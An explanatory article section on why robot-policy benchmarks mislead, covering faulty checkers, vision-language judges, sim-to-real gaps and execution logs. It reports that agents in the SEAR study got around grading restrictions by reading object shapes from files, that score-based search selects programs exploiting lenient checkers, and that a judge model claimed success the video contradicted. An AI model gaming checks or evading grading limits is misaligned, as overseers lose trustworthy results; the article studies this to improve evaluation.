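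The largest correction was to LIBERO-PRO, which alters familiar tasks to expose memorized motions. The correction raised π0.5's success rate on one group of altered tasks from 0.4% to 53.2%. The benchmark had taken each instruction from an outdated file name, so the robot received the old instruction while the checker correctly tested the new task. In one case, the robot was told to turn on a stove that the checker required to be off. A robot that followed the instruction failed, and its score looked like evidence of memorization. The original results for moved objects were more reliable. The correction raised them by at most five points, and one stayed at 34%.

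Other faults affected single tasks. These are the results for the original π0.5:

| Fault | Example | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated requirement | a shoe on a mat has to point left | 65% | 74% |
| Task complete at the start | the object's destination can be the counter it is already on | 20% | 0% |
| Wrong mass | a hammer weighs 1 gram instead of 600 | 79% | 27% |
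| Simulator version not fixed | a newer version produces different images | 62% | 88% |

The last row matters for regression tests, which could show a change of 26 points after a routine simulator update even though nobody had changed the policy. The hammer result probably overstates the harm, because the policy had learned with light objects. When a fan's mass went from 10 to 600 grams, success fell from 40% to 38%, and retraining with the correct mass raised it to 53%.

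Some checkers were too lenient. In one task, the robot had to pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin. A faster version of π0.5 knocked the bottle off the table, and the bottle rolled into the area that counted as the bin. When Chen and colleagues also required the gripper to have been above the bin just before the bottle fell in, that version's success rate dropped from 28% to 22%, while the original's stayed at 24%.

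Chen and colleagues started with tasks that had suspicious results, so their corrections are probably larger than average. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, searched 142 tasks in three benchmarks for faulty checkers. A language model read each task's instruction and its checker's code, then proposed situations in which the two would disagree. Software created these situations in the simulator and ran the unmodified checker, and a second model judged pictures of the scene. They found 61 faults, 40 that made a checker accept an incomplete task and 21 that made it reject a completed one. One checker tested whether an object was within 3 centimeters of a stand horizontally and whether the robot had sent the command to open its gripper. It passed a computer mouse that the gripper was still holding 21 centimeters above the stand.

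Song and colleagues then repaired the checkers and rescored recorded episodes of published policies. At most 9.1% of any policy's verdicts changed, and the ranking stayed the same on all three benchmarks. Results on individual tasks changed much more. In a task that requires ringing a bell, one policy's success rate fell from 95% to 20% because its gripper usually stopped above the bell, while another policy kept all its successes.

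On RoboDojo, the benchmark used for COAP, rescoring six policies revealed no false passes, but every policy had some valid successes marked as failures. Such errors may favor programs, because an agent that debugs a program against the checker can discover an unstated requirement and add it to the code. *ReSkill* (Sun, Li et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that rewrote the completion conditions of individual steps to match RoboDojo's criterion. A VLA trained on demonstrations meets such a requirement only if the demonstrations do. Rescoring raised the six policies' scores by 0.9 to 9.1 points, so any such advantage can explain only a small part of COAP's 39-point lead over the next leaderboard entry.

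### A checker calibrated on sixteen episodes

If no checker exists, an agent may have to write one. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 practiced in simulated scenes without an instruction or an outside judge. In one run, it wrote a check for whether the robot had placed an object correctly and calibrated the check on sixteen episodes. Only three of these were failures, and nothing had moved in any of the three, so a check that merely detected movement would have been right on all sixteen.

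The check later reported 699 successes, and 91% of those reports were wrong. Because the check also determined when the robot stopped, the robot didn't try another grasp in 637 episodes. The agent saved the check's verdict in its memory as a fact, and every later session started from it. This run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two other runs with the same setup. Some of that gap may be chance, since identical setups in the study sometimes differed by 20 percentage points.

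More failures would have helped only if they were of different kinds. If half of all failures involve some movement, three failures drawn at random would all lack movement one time in eight. An engineer can instead test the checker on staged failures, such as a mug beside the shelf, a mug on its side and a mug still in the gripper. Song and colleagues tested their repaired checkers this way, requiring them to accept 1,233 successful demonstrations and reject the false passes that had revealed the original faults.

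### Vision-language models as judges

On a physical robot, no simulator can supply the mug's exact position, so researchers often show a recording to a vision-language model and ask whether the robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. It scored them by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge recognizes. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

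Accuracy can make a useless judge look good when most of the attempts it judges are failures. One model trained to detect robot failures had a published accuracy of 80.6% on data in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. A judge that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well. On FailBench's balanced sample from the same source, the model labeled all 30 failed attempts as failures, but also 28 of the 30 successful ones.

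To see what 0.77 means for a test, let p be a policy's true success rate, and suppose the judge is right about 77% of successes and 77% of failures. The measured rate is

0.77p + 0.23(1 − p)

A policy that succeeds 30% of the time scores 39.2%, and about four in ten of its recorded successes are false. A policy that succeeds 40% of the time scores 44.6%. The judge's errors shrink the difference from 10 points to 5.4, so detecting it takes more than three times as many trials.

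The judges did worst when success depended on contact, as when a peg had to be fully in its hole. None exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks. Navasardyan and colleagues read one model's reasoning and found that the model tended to assume success when the images were unclear. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple before reaching the bowl, but the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl.

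Better images can help. Cropping the recording to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's average by 2.3 points. Song and colleagues' model reviewer had pictures from several cameras aimed at the relevant objects. Two people independently confirmed all 61 faults it reported, and they found no real faults among 50 cases it had rejected. This reviewer had an easier task than FailBench's judges because the software had staged each scene to make a particular disagreement visible. FailBench didn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, so today's best judges may score higher.

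### Why searching makes a lenient checker worse

A few false passes do little harm when someone tests a single program. They do more harm when an agent writes many versions and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose an ordinary version of the mug program puts the mug on the shelf in 60% of trials and never gets a false pass. Another version succeeds in only 40%, but half of its failures end with the gripper holding the mug above the shelf, which the checker accepts. Its score is

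0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 70%

With enough trials, the agent keeps the worse program. The score rises from 60% to 70% while true success falls from 60% to 40%.

If each new version has a 2% chance of containing such a flaw, the chance that at least one of n versions has it is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2% for one version, 64% for 50 and 98% for 200. Choosing the version with the highest score is enough to select for the flaw, even if the agent doesn't intend to.

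A program that exploits the checker gets false passes on new layouts too, so separate validation layouts, like those COAP uses, don't catch it, though they do protect against versions that were merely lucky. The final test needs a different checker, or a person who watches some of the recorded successes. In this example 43% of the flawed program's passes are false, so ten randomly chosen recordings of them would almost certainly include a false pass. If only 10% were false, it would take 29 recordings to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

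Hiding the judge from the agent also helps. In CodeActionBench, Lyu and colleagues never show the agent the verdict, and they record the agent's own claim of success separately. The SEAR study graded finished programs in a separate container, but some agents still got around the restrictions, for example by reading object shapes from files.

The same selection effect applies to neural policies when engineers choose among many trained networks by score or use the checker's verdict as the reward in reinforcement learning. If they use the verdict to select training data, the network learns from failures that the checker labeled as successes.

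Checking only that the program ran without errors would be worse than checking the outcome. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports on 65 simulated episodes in which a model's code produced errors. In 62 of them, later code ran without errors, but only three of those episodes completed all five goals.

### From simulation to the robot

Even a correct verdict in simulation may not hold on the physical robot. Sun and colleagues built a simulated copy of each of eight real tasks, had a coding agent develop a program in each simulation, and then ran the unchanged programs on the robot. The programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. Every task lost one or two successes out of ten, so the drop is probably not due to chance, but most of the simulated performance carried over.

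Of the 18 failures on the robot, six began with perception errors, such as missing an object hidden by a reflection. Eight happened during contact, for example when a block slipped as one arm passed it to the other. The remaining four happened at the hand-off between steps, when sensor errors made the program end a step too early or too late.

Other work also supports practice in simulation. In *Real2Gym* (2026), reusing skills learned in simulation raised average success on physical tasks from 45% to 100%. In *ASPIRE* (2026), skills learned in simulation raised a real robot's success at lifting a soda can from 65% to 95%, but the coding agent still had to adapt the programs using trials on that robot. Errors in simulated physics may also matter less than expected. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) flagged contact errors in 20.7% of one policy's episodes, but correcting for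 them raised its success rate only from 28.1% to 28.5%.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, simulation wrongly predicted how smoothly a robot would move. They measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, while a two-armed robot picked up two bottles. Two faster versions of π0.5 moved with 6% and 8% less jerk than the original in simulation, but with 35% and 43% more on the physical robot. The simulator adjusts the timing of each motion before carrying it out, which probably hid the jitter. The networks' raw outputs had 45% and 116% more jerk than the original's, so an engineer could have found the problem without a robot by checking those outputs instead of the simulated motion.

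Tests on the physical robot can also mislead if the starting scenes are too easy. In the SEAR study, agents practiced on two real arms and reset the scenes themselves. Six practice runs ended with ten successes in a row, but only one of the resulting programs succeeded in all ten scenes set up by a person, and two succeeded in only four. One task was to push a T-shaped block into a target position. The block needed to turn more than 90 degrees in 10 of the 64 starts during one agent's practice, compared with in 6 of the 10 test scenes.

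A simulator can also give an agent help that it wouldn't have on a real robot. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 391 difficult tasks. It solved 77% with full access to the simulator and unlimited resets, but 30% when it had only the robot's sensors and usually no resets. Li and colleagues describe further runs in which success rose from 28% to 53% with resets and saved states, or to 45% with access to exact object positions.

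### Which faults affect code and networks equally

A wrong instruction, a lenient checker or a 1-gram hammer can distort the results of any policy, whether it is code or a neural network, because the checker evaluates only what happened in the scene. The effect on each policy depends on its behavior, as the bell task shows.

Code and networks can differ more in how they respond to a change in hardware. Programs usually use a fixed camera position to convert pixels into coordinates. When Wang, Li and colleagues moved the simulated camera in SEAR without changing the policies, the programs' success rate fell to 9%, while a VLA kept 69%. With seven other faults, such as a miscalibrated arm, the programs still succeeded 90% of the time because they located the object again before each move. Tests of a program before deployment should therefore include a displaced camera.

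### What a record of function calls adds

When a checker reports a failure, an engineer needs to know what went wrong. A code policy can record each function call with its arguments and result. The log of a failed mug trial might look like this:

```text
locate("mug")       -> position (0.42, 0.10, 0.05)
grasp(mug)          -> success, gripper opening 0 mm
lift(0.30)          -> success
place(mug, shelf)   -> success
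```

The gripper closed completely, so it can't have been holding the mug. The first visible fault in the log is in `grasp`, whose own success check is also wrong. Real logs contain similar clues. Among SEAR episodes where the program recorded how far the gripper was open, the fingers had closed on nothing in 78% of failures and 18% of successes.

Sun and colleagues' programs record whether each step passed, with the reason and the evidence. The coding agent looks for the earliest step that went wrong and revises it. Li and colleagues report that two parts of ASPIRE, a skill library and an execution system that keeps such records, together raised success on LIBERO-PRO from 14% to 62%. Nobody tested the records alone, so their share of the gain is unknown.

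A log is only as reliable as the checks it records. Late in the development of a program for storing tools, 26 of 202 episodes failed, and in 24 of those failures every step had passed its check. Video showed that some tools were in their slots but not lying flat. The agent added a check for tilt and a routine that pressed down the raised side. Unlike in the case of the shoe on the mat, the benchmark was right and the program's checks were wrong. A log can reveal such a disagreement, but someone has to look at the scene to find out which verdict is right.

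Engineers can record a neural policy's behavior too. Chen and colleagues found faults in the benchmarks by plotting the paths of the gripper and the objects, without any function calls. Such a plot can show that a VLA closed the gripper 4 centimeters to the side of the mug, but it has no equivalent of the result of `locate` or COAP's stored positions.

The source code can also show why a trial failed when the log shows only where. Wang, Li and colleagues examined 116 failed or partly successful trials on the physical arms. In 87 of them, the policy stopped because of a limit, rule or motion that the agent itself had chosen, often after one bad attempt during practice. One program limited the arm's reach to 49 centimeters, although tilting the gripper by 15 degrees would have extended it to 56. An engineer can find that limit in the code, change it and repeat the failed trials.
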